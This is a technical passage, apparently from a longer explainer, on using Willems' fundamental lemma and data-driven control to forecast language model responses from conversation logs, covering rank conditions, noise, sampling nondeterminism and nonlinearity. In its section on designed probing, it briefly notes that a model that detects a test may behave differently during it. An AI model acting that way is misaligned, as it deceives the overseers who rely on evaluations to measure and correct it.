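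Each column is a quarter of the one before, so the rank is 1, but it needs to be 4. Although the input changes every hour, this record is less informative than the one with constant heating. In general, if the input is a fixed linear function of the state, the rank never exceeds $n$, however long the record is (Cao and Wang, 2025, *Informativity Conditions for Multiple Signals*).

The true law fits this record perfectly, but so do $y(t+1)=0.25\,y(t)$, in which the heater has no effect, and $y(t+1)=-u(t)$, in which heating makes the room colder. All three laws give the same forecast as long as the person at the thermometer keeps to the same rule. The record is therefore enough to predict what happens under that rule, but not what happens if the rule changes.

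The same difficulty arises if language model users ask for more detail whenever an answer is short. The next answer is usually longer, but the analyst cannot tell how much of the increase the request caused and how much would have happened anyway.

Real users are less predictable than this, which helps. Part of each message reacts to the previous answer and part comes from the user's own purposes, as in $u(t)=-0.25\,y(t)+v(t)$. Substituting this into the room's law gives

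$$y(t+1)=0.25\,y(t)+v(t),$$

which is again a controllable LTI system of order one, with $v$ as its input. If $v$ is persistently exciting of order $L+n$, the lemma guarantees that the windows of $v$ and $y$ have rank $mL+n$. The windows of $u$ and $y$ then have the same rank, because adding or subtracting $0.25\,y$ converts one set into the other. What matters is thus the variety in the part of the messages that earlier answers do not determine.

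Differences between users also help. If four people control the same room with the rules $u=-0.1y$, $-0.2y$, $-0.3y$ and $-0.4y$, each record alone has rank 1, but the four together have rank 4. Van Waarde and colleagues extended the lemma to several records with this possibility in mind, since a single record from normal operation may vary too little even when a collection of archived records varies enough.

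This fix is sensitive to small measurement errors, though. Suppose all four records start at 1 degree, and we want to forecast a room that starts at the outside temperature, with the heater off for two hours and set to 1 in the third. The forecast should be zero throughout, since heat added in the third hour shows up only in the fourth. To get that forecast, we have to weight the four records by about 167, −500, 500 and −167. If each recorded third-hour temperature were wrong by a hundredth of a degree, the forecast for that hour could be wrong by 13 degrees.

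### How strongly a record excites a system

Rank counts the directions present in the data, however faintly they appear. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly each of a set of perpendicular directions appears, and the rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. If the smallest singular value that the rank condition requires to be nonzero is close to zero, some direction of the system's behaviour is barely present in the record.

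For systems whose state can be measured, Coulson, van Waarde and Dörfler (2022), in *Robust Fundamental Lemma for Data-driven Control*, replace the yes-or-no rank condition on the input with a threshold on the smallest singular value of the input's Hankel matrix. In this setting, the error in an estimated model is at most the size of the noise divided by the smallest singular value of the data matrix, so a record of full rank can still give an arbitrarily bad estimate. They fed a simulated two-state system the same 50 random inputs at full strength, at 5 per cent and at 1 per cent, with identical noise each time. The strongest input was about ten times the size of the noise and the weakest about a tenth. All three inputs satisfied the rank condition, but the controllers built on the data did worse as the input became weaker.

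A single threshold can hide differences between directions. In *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications*, Berberich, Iannelli and colleagues (2022) use a matrix as the lower bound instead of a number, which allows for some directions being much better excited than others. They find that the data are richest in the directions an input reaches easily.

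This is why similar prompts add little information to a log. A six-turn exchange that exactly repeats an earlier one adds a column to the matrix but does not raise its rank. A paraphrase adds a new direction, but only as strong as the small difference between the two embeddings. A thousand variants of "summarise this email" mostly enlarge singular values that were already large.

A log can pass the rank test and still be unusable. *When Persistency is not Exciting in Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Giacomelli, Klädtke and colleagues, 2026) shows this in simulations of systems whose operators cannot apply white noise, an input that is equally strong at all frequencies. When the input covered too narrow a band of frequencies, the data met the standard rank conditions, but the equations were so sensitive to small errors that the controllers failed to follow their targets. Conversations also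 differ from white noise, since people tend to stay on a topic for several turns. The simulations concern control, but weights that magnify errors spoil forecasts too.

### Counting the turns

The size of the problem depends on how the text is converted to numbers. This example uses embeddings of 384 numbers, a common size for small embedding models, as the inputs, and windows of $L=6$ turns. It assumes that the system is linear and has order 100. Both assumptions are generous, and the order is a guess.

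| Condition | Calculation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent excitation of order 106, one record | $385\times106-1$ | 40,809 turns |
| Persistent excitation of order 106, many conversations | $384\times106$ | 40,704 columns |
| Direct rank condition | $384\times6+100$ | 2,404 independent windows |

The row for many conversations is discouraging because a conversation shorter than 106 turns contributes no columns. If every conversation had exactly 106 turns, each would contribute one column, and the log would need 40,704 conversations, or about 4.3 million turns.

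Cao and Wang propose adding the Hankel matrices together instead of setting them side by side. This keeps the computation small, but all the records must have the same length, and each must be as long as a single record would need to be to suffice on its own, so the method doesn't help with short conversations.

The direct rank condition is far weaker. A ten-turn conversation contains five windows of six turns, so 481 such conversations could in principle be enough, though they would have to be unusually varied. If users' messages depend on the system's state through a fixed linear rule, and the part that doesn't depend on the state varies in only 50 of the 384 directions, the windows have rank at most $50\times6+100=400$, however many conversations the log holds.

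Conversations of exactly six turns would not be enough either. Every new conversation with the same system prompt begins in the same state, but covering the state's 100 dimensions requires windows that start in different states. A log of only six-turn conversations therefore reaches rank 2,305 at most, with 2,304 dimensions from the messages and one from the shared starting state. The remaining dimensions have to come from windows that begin partway through longer conversations.

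The size of the output also limits how short the lag can be. Predicting one turn ahead with a six-turn window leaves at most five turns to determine the state, so the lag must be five or less. If the output is also a vector of 384 numbers, the lag can be as short as one turn. If the output is a single number, such as the length of the response, a system of order 100 whose state has no unobservable part has a lag of 100, so a six-turn window is too short to determine its state.

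A wrong guess about the order affects the required length of a single record far more than the required number of independent windows. If the order were 1,000, a single record would need 387,309 turns, while the direct rank condition would need 3,304 independent windows.

### Inputs that the log omits

So far the log has contained every input. As the weather example in the OpenTelemetry conventions showed, many logs leave out system prompts, retrieved documents or tool results. In control engineering, such an input is an unmeasured disturbance. Sunshine is one for the heated room:

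$$y(t+1)=0.5\,y(t)+u(t)+d(t).$$

If $d$ never changes, it does little harm. It acts like gravity in the example of the thrown objects, and requiring the weights to sum to one accounts for it. A fixed system prompt would be equally harmless if it only added a constant. But an instruction to answer in French, for example, changes the response to every message in a way that no constant can represent.

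When the sunshine varies freely and nobody records it, the three temperatures in a window can take any values, whatever the heater does. The matrix of windows can then reach rank 6, its number of rows. At that rank, every possible future is a weighted sum of the recorded windows, so the record can't rule out any of them. Random outputs raise the rank in the same way.

A disturbance that varies with the recorded input is harder to notice. Suppose a blind always lets in exactly as much warmth as the heater supplies, so $d(t)=u(t)$. The record then follows $y(t+1)=0.5\,y(t)+2u(t)$ exactly, and forecasts based on it are right until someone replaces the blind. Software that retrieves documents according to the user's message creates a similar problem. An analyst who cannot see the documents attributes their effect to the message, and the forecasts fail when the operator changes the document collection,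 even though the language model is the same.

Logging the retrieved text would supply the missing input but require more data. Another 384 numbers for that text would double $m$ to 768 and raise the minimum for a single record to 81,513 turns. Even then, if the retrieved text were a fixed linear function of the message, no amount of logging could separate the effects of the two inputs unless someone varied the documents independently of the messages.

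### Designed probing

An analyst who can send messages as well as read them needs much less data. *Beyond Persistent Excitation* (van Waarde, 2021) gives a method for choosing each input based on the data so far. At each step, the analyst finds a linear relation that all the recorded windows satisfy and picks an input that violates it. If the latest measurements already violate every such relation, any input will do. The rank rises by one at every step, so the experiment needs only $n+(m+1)L-1$ samples, the fewest possible with any method. For the embeddings, that is 2,409 turns instead of 40,809.

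*Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability* (2025) explains that the saving comes from adapting the experiment to one system, because earlier samples already contain information about that system and its starting state. *The shortest experiment for linear system identification* (Camlibel, van Waarde and Rapisarda, 2024) extends the approach to the more realistic case in which the experimenter knows only upper bounds on the lag and the order. In that case, the experimenter doesn't know how long the shortest experiment is until it ends.

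Almost any input violates a given relation. Van Waarde notes that, when the state is measurable, independent random inputs drawn from a normal distribution also achieve the minimum with probability one. So an analyst would probably not need to construct strange prompts. Drawing messages at random from a large and varied collection, without regard to the previous answers, breaks the feedback and may supply most of the variety. The probing can also be split into short conversations instead of a single one of 2,409 turns. Seven-turn conversations contain two windows each, one of which starts partway through, so at least 1,202 of them are needed, or 8,414 turns, which a script could run.

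These guarantees hold for exact data from linear systems. *The informativity approach* describes experiment design for noisy data as largely unexplored. Probing also loses an advantage of logs, which record what users actually send. If the system is nonlinear, its answers to random messages may reveal little about its answers to ordinary ones, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. An operator can get some of the benefit of both by randomising a small choice in real traffic, such as which of two equally suitable documents the software retrieves.

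### A rank check for a log

Before making any forecast, an analyst can check what a log is missing. The main tool is the singular value decomposition, which computes all the singular values of a matrix. It can be slow. Mishra, Markovsky and Grossmann report in *Data-Driven Tests for Controllability* that the running time of their test, which relies on this decomposition, grows with the cube of the record's length, so doubling the log makes the test take about eight times as long. Controllability, usually treated as a necessary assumption, can be tested from a sufficiently exciting record if the analyst knows the system's order exactly. With only an upper bound on the order, the record can at most prove that the system is not controllable.

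The check itself has five steps.

1. Convert the messages and responses to vectors and cut each conversation into windows of $L$ turns, without letting a window run from one conversation into the next. Set all the windows side by side in one matrix. *MATLAB code reproducing the simulation results in "Identifiability in the Behavioral Setting"* includes a short function that does this for several records.

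2. Compute the singular values of the input rows alone. There should be $mL$ of them clearly above zero, or 2,304 for the embeddings. The log holds the users' messages exactly, so this step works even when the responses are random. A log that fails here cannot meet the direct rank condition.

3. Add the output rows and compute the rank again. For exact data from a linear system with a sufficiently exciting input, Camlibel and colleagues show that this rank minus $mL$ is the order. The analyst can then compare it with the order assumed at the start.

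4. Repeat with windows one turn longer. Once the windows are longer than the lag, the rank should rise by exactly $m$ with each additional turn, according to the dimension formula that Markovsky, Alsalti and Müller, in *Numerical methods for linear time-invariant systems analysis and design*, give for the behaviour of an LTI system. For the embeddings, that is 384. If the rank keeps rising by 768, the number of inputs and outputs together, the windows are placing no restriction on the responses. Either they are still too short, or noise, nonlinearity or a missing input has filled the space.

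5. Solve for the weights that reproduce the new conversation's recent turns and planned messages. If no weights come close, the conversation lies outside what the log covers. If the weights fit but run into the hundreds, like those in the example of the four thermostat rules, small errors in the recorded responses will swamp the forecast. A log that failed the earlier steps may still pass this one for a conversation that resembles those already in it.

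## Random outputs and noisy records

Every forecast for the heated room so far came from an exact record. Real thermometer readings contain errors, and even one of a hundredth of a degree can mean that the equation for the weights no longer restricts the forecast.

### How a small error admits every forecast

The room again follows $y(t+1)=0.5\,y(t)+u(t)$. The windows are two hours long, the shortest possible, and the record covers five hours with one pulse of heat in the third. The true temperatures are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0.5 degrees, but the thermometer reads 0.01 in the second hour.

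| Recorded window | Inputs | Outputs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 1–2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.01 | $g_1$ |
| Hours 2–3 | 0, 1 | 0.01, 0 | $g_2$ |
| Hours 3–4 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | $g_3$ |
| Hours 4–5 | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 | $g_4$ |

Suppose the room is now 4 degrees warmer than the air outside, the heater adds 2 degrees this hour, and it will be off in the next. Matching the inputs gives $g_3=2$ and $g_2=0$, and matching the current temperature gives $g_4=4$. The forecast for the next hour is then

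$$0.01\,g_1+g_3+0.5\,g_4=4+0.01\,g_1.$$

No equation restricts $g_1$, the weight on the first window. In the exact record this does not matter, because that window contains only zeros. In the noisy record, the forecast can be any temperature, depending on the value chosen for $g_1$. For example, a weight of 2,600 gives a forecast of 30 degrees, and a weight of −1,400 gives −10.

Measurement errors generally have the same effect as the unrecorded sunshine. An exact record can rule out futures because its data matrix leaves some directions empty, and the errors fill them. Yin, Iannelli and Smith (2020) note in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control* that noisy data almost surely give the matrix full row rank. Without further restrictions on the weights, the equation then rules out no future, and Klädtke and Schulze Darup (2025) call it "meaningless" in *On data usage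 and predictive behavior of data-driven predictive control*.

Collecting more data makes this worse. If messages and responses are both embeddings of 384 numbers, each six-turn window contains 4,608 numbers. Forecasting the sixth response from the five earlier turns and the sixth message requires solving 4,224 equations. With fewer than 4,224 noisy windows, usually no weights match a new conversation exactly. With 4,608 sufficiently varied windows, which 922 ten-turn conversations would supply, any conceivable sixth response can be matched by some set of weights.

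### Low-rank approximation

The singular values of the room's noisy matrix are 1.5, 1, 1 and about 0.0067. An exact matrix would have rank $mL+n=3$, so the smallest value is presumably noise. Markovsky and colleagues describe a simple repair:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the matrix of windows.
2. Keep the $mL+n$ strongest directions and discard the others.
3. Find the combination of the remaining directions that best fits the known part of the new trajectory, and read the forecast from the same combination.

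For the room this gives 4.00 degrees, the right answer to two decimals. The three remaining directions obey approximately

$$y(t+1)=0.5\,y(t)+u(t)-0.005\,u(t+1),$$

so a trace of the error survives as a small effect of heating that has not happened yet. Engineers often set such terms to zero afterwards.

The repair requires knowing the system's order, or at least seeing a clear gap between large and small singular values. The noise must also be weaker than the weakest direction in the true data. The repair breaks the Hankel structure, so the same hour may have different temperatures in different windows. Requiring the repaired matrix to keep that structure gives the maximum-likelihood estimate when the noise is independent and Gaussian, but the optimisation is nonconvex, and an algorithm may stop at a local optimum.

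A very large dataset can help with strong noise. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma with Large Noisy Fragmented Dataset* (Kiani and Lagoa, 2026) uses the fact that exact trajectories have no component in some directions, so any component that appears there must be noise. The method averages over many experiments and searches for the noise mean and mean square whose removal brings those components closest to zero. In a simulated system with three state variables and two inputs, it estimated a mean of 1.03 and a mean square of 5.08, and the true values were 1 and 5.

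That took 10,000 experiments of 30 steps each, or 300,000 steps. For an exact record of the same system with the same window length, the lemma's minimum is 14 steps. Kiani and Lagoa also assume they know the order, and that the noise is independent over time with a distribution that never changes.

### Penalties on the weights

The absurd forecast of 30 degrees needs a weight of 2,600, while the correct one needs only weights of 2 and 4, which suggests preferring small weights. Minimising the sum of the squared weights sets $g_1$ to zero and gives a forecast of 4 degrees. This least-norm choice is the simplest version of the method for noisy data. The formulas in the tutorial by Markovsky and colleagues show that it always gives the same forecast as an ordinary least-squares regression of the recorded future outputs on everything else in the windows.

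Since the new trajectory's initial window also contains errors, there is little point in matching its outputs exactly. A common method matches the inputs and minimises

$$\lVert Y_pg-y_{\text{ini}}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of large weights. In the room this gives $g_4=4/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.001$ the forecast is still almost exactly 4 degrees, but with $\lambda=1$ it falls to 3.

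Another penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights, called the 1-norm, which tends to set many of them to zero. For exact data, $mL+n$ nonzero weights are always enough, and penalizing the 1-norm is easier to compute than enforcing that limit directly. Klädtke and Schulze Darup prove that a controller with this penalty never uses some of its data. In their example with eight random points, it ignores five. A window well inside the cloud formed by all the windows and their mirror images gets zero weight, because larger windows can produce the same result with smaller weights. On a log, the penalty would tend to give more weight to extreme conversations than to typical ones, which seems a poor way to forecast ordinary use.

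Neither penalty requires a probability distribution for the noise, but choosing $\lambda$ amounts to guessing how large the errors are. For example, Markovsky and colleagues show that the 1-norm can protect against the worst possible error of a given size in each recorded window. Yin and colleagues found $\lambda$ difficult to choose in simulations of DeePC, the controller built on the lemma. The best value changed with the noise level and even between runs with the same noise level.

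### Maximum-likelihood weighting

Yin and colleagues calculate the penalty from the noise instead of tuning it. If every recorded output has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the errors in the recorded future outputs add an error with variance $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$ to a one-step forecast. If the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees, this added error has a standard deviation of about 0.045 degrees for the forecast of 4 degrees and 26 degrees for the forecast of 30 degrees.

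Their method looks for the weights that make the observed initial window most probable while keeping this inherited error small. It starts from the least-norm weights and repeatedly solves the penalised problem above with

$$\lambda=\frac{N\sigma_{\text{ini}}^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}+L\sigma^2,$$

where $N$ is the forecast horizon and $\sigma_{\text{ini}}^2$ is the error variance in the initial window. This is the formula for a single output. In the room it gives $\lambda\approx0.0002$, and the forecast stays at 4.00 degrees. The derivation assumes exact inputs and independent Gaussian errors, with one variance throughout the record.

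In *Data-driven Prediction and Control Through the Lens of System Identification*, Iannelli (2022) used 1,000 random systems, each with three to eight state variables, to compare three ways of choosing the weights. The method in the middle row uses a penalty derived from the Wasserstein distance between probability distributions.

| Mean squared forecast error | Noise variance 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
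| Least-norm weights | 0.115 | 0.558 | 1.106 |
| Wasserstein-based penalty | 0.113 | 0.548 | 1.091 |
| Maximum-likelihood weights | 0.099 | 0.476 | 0.915 |

Maximum likelihood reduces the error by 14 to 17 per cent compared with the least-norm weights, while the other penalty reduces it by less than 2 per cent. These gains are useful but modest, and they come from simulations in which the noise exactly matches the method's assumptions. In the control tests by Yin and colleagues, maximum likelihood also beat a penalised controller whose $\lambda$ they had chosen with hindsight for every run. The penalised controller did slightly better only when the noise variance was below 0.05.

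### When the system itself is random

A thermometer error doesn't affect the room itself, but a gust of wind through an open window cools it, and half of that effect remains an hour later. The wind is a disturbance, like the sunshine. When there are such gusts, the past data and the planned heating no longer determine the next temperature, even if the data are perfect.

A recorded disturbance can serve as another input, as in *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2023). This raises the required rank, from 4 to 7 for three-hour windows of the room. But the forecaster still doesn't know the future wind, so the forecast has to be probabilistic.

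Faulwasser, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral theory for stochastic systems?*, write random quantities as series, a technique that goes back to Norbert Wiener in the 1930s. Let $\zeta$ be a standard normal random variable. A temperature with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5 is then $4+0.5\,\zeta$, with coefficients 4 and 0.5. After an hour with 2 degrees of heating and no wind, it is

$$0.5\,(4+0.5\,\zeta)+2=4+0.25\,\zeta.$$

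Each coefficient follows the room's law, the first with an input of 2 and the second with an input of zero. A forecaster can therefore find both from the same recorded windows by solving for a separate set of weights for each. The variance, however, falls to a quarter of its value instead of half, so a sequence of variances is not a trajectory of the room. This is one reason to work with series coefficients instead of means and variances.

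The method covers many non-Gaussian distributions, as long as the variances are finite, but the system must still be LTI. The data must also include the disturbances that occurred during the recording. Li and Mo (2025) point out in *Conditional Generative Modeling of Stochastic LTI Systems* that these disturbances usually can't be observed, so they have to be estimated separately.

Li and Mo avoid this step with a model that draws random samples of the future outputs, given an initial window and the planned inputs. As the library of recorded trajectories grows, the distribution of the samples converges to a limit. As the initial window gets longer, that limit converges exponentially to the best possible forecast, which a Kalman filter would compute from full knowledge of the system.

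The system must be LTI, and the noise must have the same distribution at every step. The main analysis assumes Gaussian noise, but an extension requires only zero mean and finite variance. The recorded inputs must come from a linear controller with added random variation, and the forecaster must know that controller's internal state unless the inputs did not depend on the outputs. Chatbot users, who choose each message after reading the last reply, do not fit this description.

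The version of the lemma in *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* turns a distribution over trajectories into a distribution over weights $g$. It requires a noise-free record and a controllable LTI system with deterministic dynamics, so uncertainty can enter only through the starting state and the inputs. Random dynamics need a different treatment, which assumes the transition probabilities are known.

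The paper also explains why distributions are easier to combine than trajectories. In the nonlinear system $x(t+1)=x(t)^2+u(t)$ with zero input, a state of 0 stays at 0 and a state of 1 stays at 1. The average of these two trajectories stays at 0.5, which is impossible for the system because it would move from 0.5 to 0.25. But the system can follow each trajectory with probability 0.5. Likewise, a model may refuse a request half the time and answer it half the time, although no reply is halfway between the two.

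### Sampling depends on the conversation

The remedies above mostly assume noise with constant variance, but the variance changes from draw to draw when sampling from a language model. Suppose only two tokens are in contention and the temperature is 1. If their logits differ by 4, the model picks the higher-scoring token 98 per cent of the time. If the logits are equal, it picks each token half the time. When the draw is scored as 1 for the first token and 0 for the second, the variance is about 0.018 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, 14 times as much. The difference comes entirely from the context, which is the system's state. A method that assumes a single $\sigma^2$ gives both draws equal weight.

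The drawn token also becomes part of the context. If a reply begins with "Unfortunately", the rest will probably be a refusal, and the user's next message will respond to that refusal. So the randomness acts more like the gust of wind than the thermometer error. Smoothing the initial window of a conversation would be a mistake, because the model continues from the words it drew, not from an average of words it might have drawn. Unlike a thermometer, a complete log records exactly what entered the state, but converting the text to an embedding or a length loses some of that information.

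Random sampling does not by itself rule out a linear forecast. Any numerical readout of a response equals its average, given the conversation so far, plus a deviation that averages zero. If that average were a linear function of the last few turns, least squares would recover the function from enough sufficiently varied data, even though the deviations are larger in some conversations than in others. Randomness would then mainly increase the amount of data needed. This argument does not show that the average is close to linear.

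### Different answers at temperature zero

Repeated requests can produce different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always chooses the highest-scoring token. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a large open-weight Qwen model at temperature zero and received 80 different completions (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

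The cause is that computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the texts diverge from there. Different hardware can change the rounding too. When He's team rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 completions were identical, though the server ran more slowly.

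For an outside customer, other users' traffic is therefore an unrecorded input. Even at temperature zero, two different answers to the same request don't prove that the provider has changed the model.

### Forecasting a distribution

The same conversation can continue in many ways, so it makes sense to predict a distribution of responses. A forecaster might predict a 30 per cent chance of refusal, or a range that should contain the reply's length nine times out of ten. One reply can't confirm or refute such a forecast, so it has to be tested over many conversations. About 30 per cent of the conversations given a 30 per cent chance of refusal should end in refusal.

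Estimating the distribution from replies alone takes many samples. If the true refusal rate is 30 per cent, 100 repetitions of a request give an estimate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Reducing the error to one point takes 2,100 repetitions. An ordinary log rarely contains the same conversation twice, so the forecaster has to pool similar conversations and assume that their reply distributions are alike.

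Log-probabilities reduce the need to repeat requests, if the endpoint returns them. A single request for a yes-or-no answer can show that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Estimating that from sampled answers would take many requests. For a longer reply, the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of that exact text. This does not give the overall chance of a refusal, which is the sum of the probabilities of the countless ways the model could phrase one. Endpoints also tend to return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

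Log-probabilities also let us move the randomness from the output to the input. We can treat the log-probabilities as the output and every token in the conversation, including those the model sampled, as a recorded input. If the log contains the whole context, the output is then a fixed function of the recorded text, apart from rounding. This nearly meets the lemma's requirement of an exact record, but the function is a neural network, and its nonlinearity can give the matrix of windows full rank, just as noise does.

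## Why nonlinearity defeats the lemma, and the extensions that recover part of it

Suppose the heater's output grows with the square of the current, so that $y(t+1)=0.5\,y(t)+u(t)^2$. For currents of 2 and then −1, the forecasts from the seven-hour record are 4 degrees and then 1 degree, but the room reaches 6 and then 4. The record was exact, and its single pulse was persistently exciting of the order that the lemma requires. A rank check would not have revealed the problem, because the three-hour windows have rank 4, the rank expected for a linear system with one input and order one.

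Persistent excitation guarantees that the input varies enough over time to tell linear systems apart, but it doesn't depend on how many different levels the input takes. This record contains only two levels, so every law of the form $y(t+1)=0.5\,y(t)+f(u(t))$ with $f(0)=0$ and $f(1)=1$ fits it perfectly, and under such a law a current of 2 could add any amount of heat. Recording a third level would determine $f$ only at that level. Without an assumption about the shape of $f$, no finite number of recorded levels would determine it everywhere.

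### What a richer record does

Suppose the analyst does try a current of 2. The analyst runs two one-hour experiments, both starting with the room at the outside temperature. The heater's current is 1 in the first experiment and 2 in the second.

| | Current, hour 1 | Current, hour 2 | Temperature, hour 1 | Temperature, hour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second experiment | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
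| Twice the first minus the second | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The last row describes a room that starts at the outside temperature and, with the heater off, is 2 degrees colder than outside an hour later. This heater cannot cool a room, but the linear method treats the row as a valid trajectory, so it can add any multiple of it to any forecast. With the richer record, the method therefore allows every answer, as it did with noisy data, instead of the single wrong answer it gave with the poor record.

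A two-hour history of either heater has three free numbers, the starting temperature and two currents, so the possible histories form a three-dimensional surface in four-dimensional space. Weighted sums of points on the linear heater's surface stay on it because it is flat, but the squared heater's surface is curved, and weighted sums of its points fill the whole space. Building new trajectories from the columns of a data matrix relies on superposition, the rule that weighted sums of trajectories are also trajectories. Nonlinear systems do not obey this rule, as *Data-driven predictive control of nonlinear systems using weighted regularization* (2026) points out.

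### Why language models break superposition

Prompts cannot be added, since half of "translate this letter" plus half of "summarise this letter" is not a message. Their embeddings can be added, but the sum is seldom the embedding of any text. Many embedding models also scale every vector to length one, so twice an embedding is never an embedding. These facts alone do not rule out an accurate forecast, because the conversations could still lie inside the behaviour of a larger linear system. The forecast's accuracy depends on whether a message whose embedding is a weighted sum of other embeddings gets, on average, the same weighted sum of their responses.

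The design of transformers gives no reason to expect this. A transformer combines information from different tokens through attention, which computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The model multiplies the latest token's query by every token's key to get scores, converts these to weights with the softmax function (the formula that also turns logits into probabilities), and adds up the values using those weights. In a toy version, each token is one number that serves as its own query, key and value. If the tokens are 2 and 1, with 1 the latest, the scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 1.73. Doubling both tokens makes the scores 8 and 4, the weights 0.98 and 0.02, and the output 3.96. A linear operation would have doubled the output to 3.46. Real models repeat attention over dozens of layers, with other nonlinear steps in between.

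The final step from logits to probabilities adds another nonlinearity. When only two tokens are plausible, a lead of 2 in the logits gives the leading token a probability of 88 per cent, and a lead of 4 gives it 98 per cent. Log-probabilities avoid this final nonlinearity because the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities is proportional to the difference between their logits.

How far a model departs from linearity in ordinary use has to be measured rather than inferred from the arguments above, because a nonlinear function can be nearly linear over the range of inputs it receives.

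### A superposition test

The weights that predicted the fourth ball thrown from a cliff, −1, 1 and 1 on the other three throws, also provide a simple test of superposition. Consider chemistry requests about either a harmless or an explosive substance, asking for either an explanation or step-by-step instructions. Suppose the four embeddings form a parallelogram, so that the same weights on the other three give the embedding of the request for instructions about the explosive. Suppose the model refuses 2 in 100 requests to explain the harmless substance, 6 in 100 to explain the explosive, and 5 in 100 for instructions about the harmless substance. Superposition then predicts −2 + 6 + 5 = 9 refusals in 100 for instructions about the explosive. If the model actually refuses 90, the gap is 81 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, and superposition has failed. Refusal in this example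 depends on the combination of the substance and the kind of answer requested, which a sum of separate effects cannot express.

Real embeddings rarely form exact parallelograms, so a general test needs more conversations and has to solve for the weights.

1. Collect varied conversations and set some aside as targets. With the model and its settings fixed, resend each recorded history $R$ times and average a numerical readout of the response. Chat endpoints commonly accept a complete history, so only the last response varies.
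2. For each target, find small weights $g_i$ that sum to one and reproduce the embeddings of its history from those of the other conversations. Drop the targets that no such weights reproduce closely.
3. Compute the gap $d=\bar y_*-\sum_i g_i\bar y_i$ between the target's average response and the weighted sum. If average responses are linear apart from a constant, $d$ has mean zero and variance $\tfrac1R\left(s_*^2+\sum_i g_i^2s_i^2\right)$, where $s_*^2$ and $s_i^2$ are the variances of individual responses.
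4. Average $d^2$ over the targets, subtract the average of that variance, and divide by the variance of the targets' average responses. A result near 0 means that superposition works well for this traffic. A result near 1 means that it does no better than always predicting the overall average.

The size of a departure from superposition matters more than its statistical significance, because with enough repetitions even a trivial departure becomes significant. An analyst who has only a log and cannot resend inputs can compare a linear forecast with a flexible nonlinear one on conversations that neither has used. If the nonlinear forecast is reliably better, superposition fails, but if it is no better, the log may be too small to show the difference.

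The outcome depends on the embedding and the readout as well as the language model. In the chemistry example, adding one coordinate that marks requests for dangerous instructions would make the refusal rate almost exactly linear. Most extensions of the lemma use the same idea, adding coordinates until the law becomes linear.

### Nonlinearities of a known form

The squared heater is a Hammerstein system, in which a fixed nonlinear function transforms the input before it reaches a linear system. An analyst who knows the function can apply it to all the inputs and then use the lemma as before. Squaring leaves the recorded currents unchanged, since they were all 0 or 1, and turns the planned currents of 2 and −1 into 4 and 1. The forecasts become 4×1 + 4×0.5 = 6 degrees and then 1×1 + 4×0.5 + 4×0.25 = 4 degrees, both correct.

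An analyst who knows only that the heat is a mixture of the current and its square can treat the two as separate inputs. The minimum record then grows from 7 hours to 3×4 − 1 = 11 hours. The old record now fails the excitation condition because its rows for the current and the squared current are identical. Whether a record is varied enough therefore depends on which laws the analyst considers possible.

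In a Wiener system, the nonlinear function acts on the output instead, as in a thermometer with an uneven scale, and the analyst has to undo it. Shang and colleagues note that these extensions require a change of variables and that earlier nonlinear versions of the lemma generally require knowing the form of the nonlinearity.

Bilinear systems multiply the input by the state. For example, opening a window removes heat in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures:

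$$y(t+1)=0.5\,y(t)-0.3\,u(t)\,y(t),$$

where $u$ is now how far the window is open. If the product $u(t)y(t)$ counts as another input, the law is linear again. The forecaster must then proceed one hour at a time, since the next product depends on the next temperature.

An instruction to answer in French also works more like a product than a sum, because it changes the effect of every later message. If each message and each response is an embedding of 384 numbers, there are 147,456 products of one message coordinate with one response coordinate. For six-turn windows and a system of order 100, counting all these products as extra inputs raises the direct rank requirement from 2,404 independent windows to 887,140.

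The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) lists further extensions, including one to linear parameter-varying systems, whose law is linear at every moment but changes with another quantity. To use any of these extensions, the analyst has to know in advance which class the system belongs to.

### Staying close to one operating point

Any smooth law is almost linear over a small enough range. If the current stays near 2, we can write it as $2+\delta$, and the heat is $4+4\delta+\delta^2$. Dropping the last term gives a good approximation for a current of 2.1 (4.4 instead of 4.41) but a poor one for a current of −1 (−8 instead of 1).

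De Persis and Tesi use this local linearity in *Formulas for Data-driven Control* to stabilise a nonlinear system around an unstable equilibrium, such as a pendulum's upright position. Shang and colleagues describe another controller that constantly replaces its record with the latest measurements, so that the linear approximation moves with the system. The controller's weights must sum to one because the approximation contains a constant, like the 4 in the formula above.

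This suits machines that move gradually, but a user can change the subject completely in one message, and a single conversation never supplies the thousands of windows a new record would need. Responses are also random. Keeping the messages similar makes the relationship between messages and responses closer to linear, but it also shrinks the differences between average responses, so the random variation hides them.

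### Kernel methods

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two windows are. It equals the dot product of two lists of features, which may be infinitely long, but the analyst only has to compute the similarity. Hou and Raginsky (2026), in *A Behavioral Framework for Data-Driven Modeling of Nonlinear Systems*, use kernels to extend Willems' approach to systems of the form

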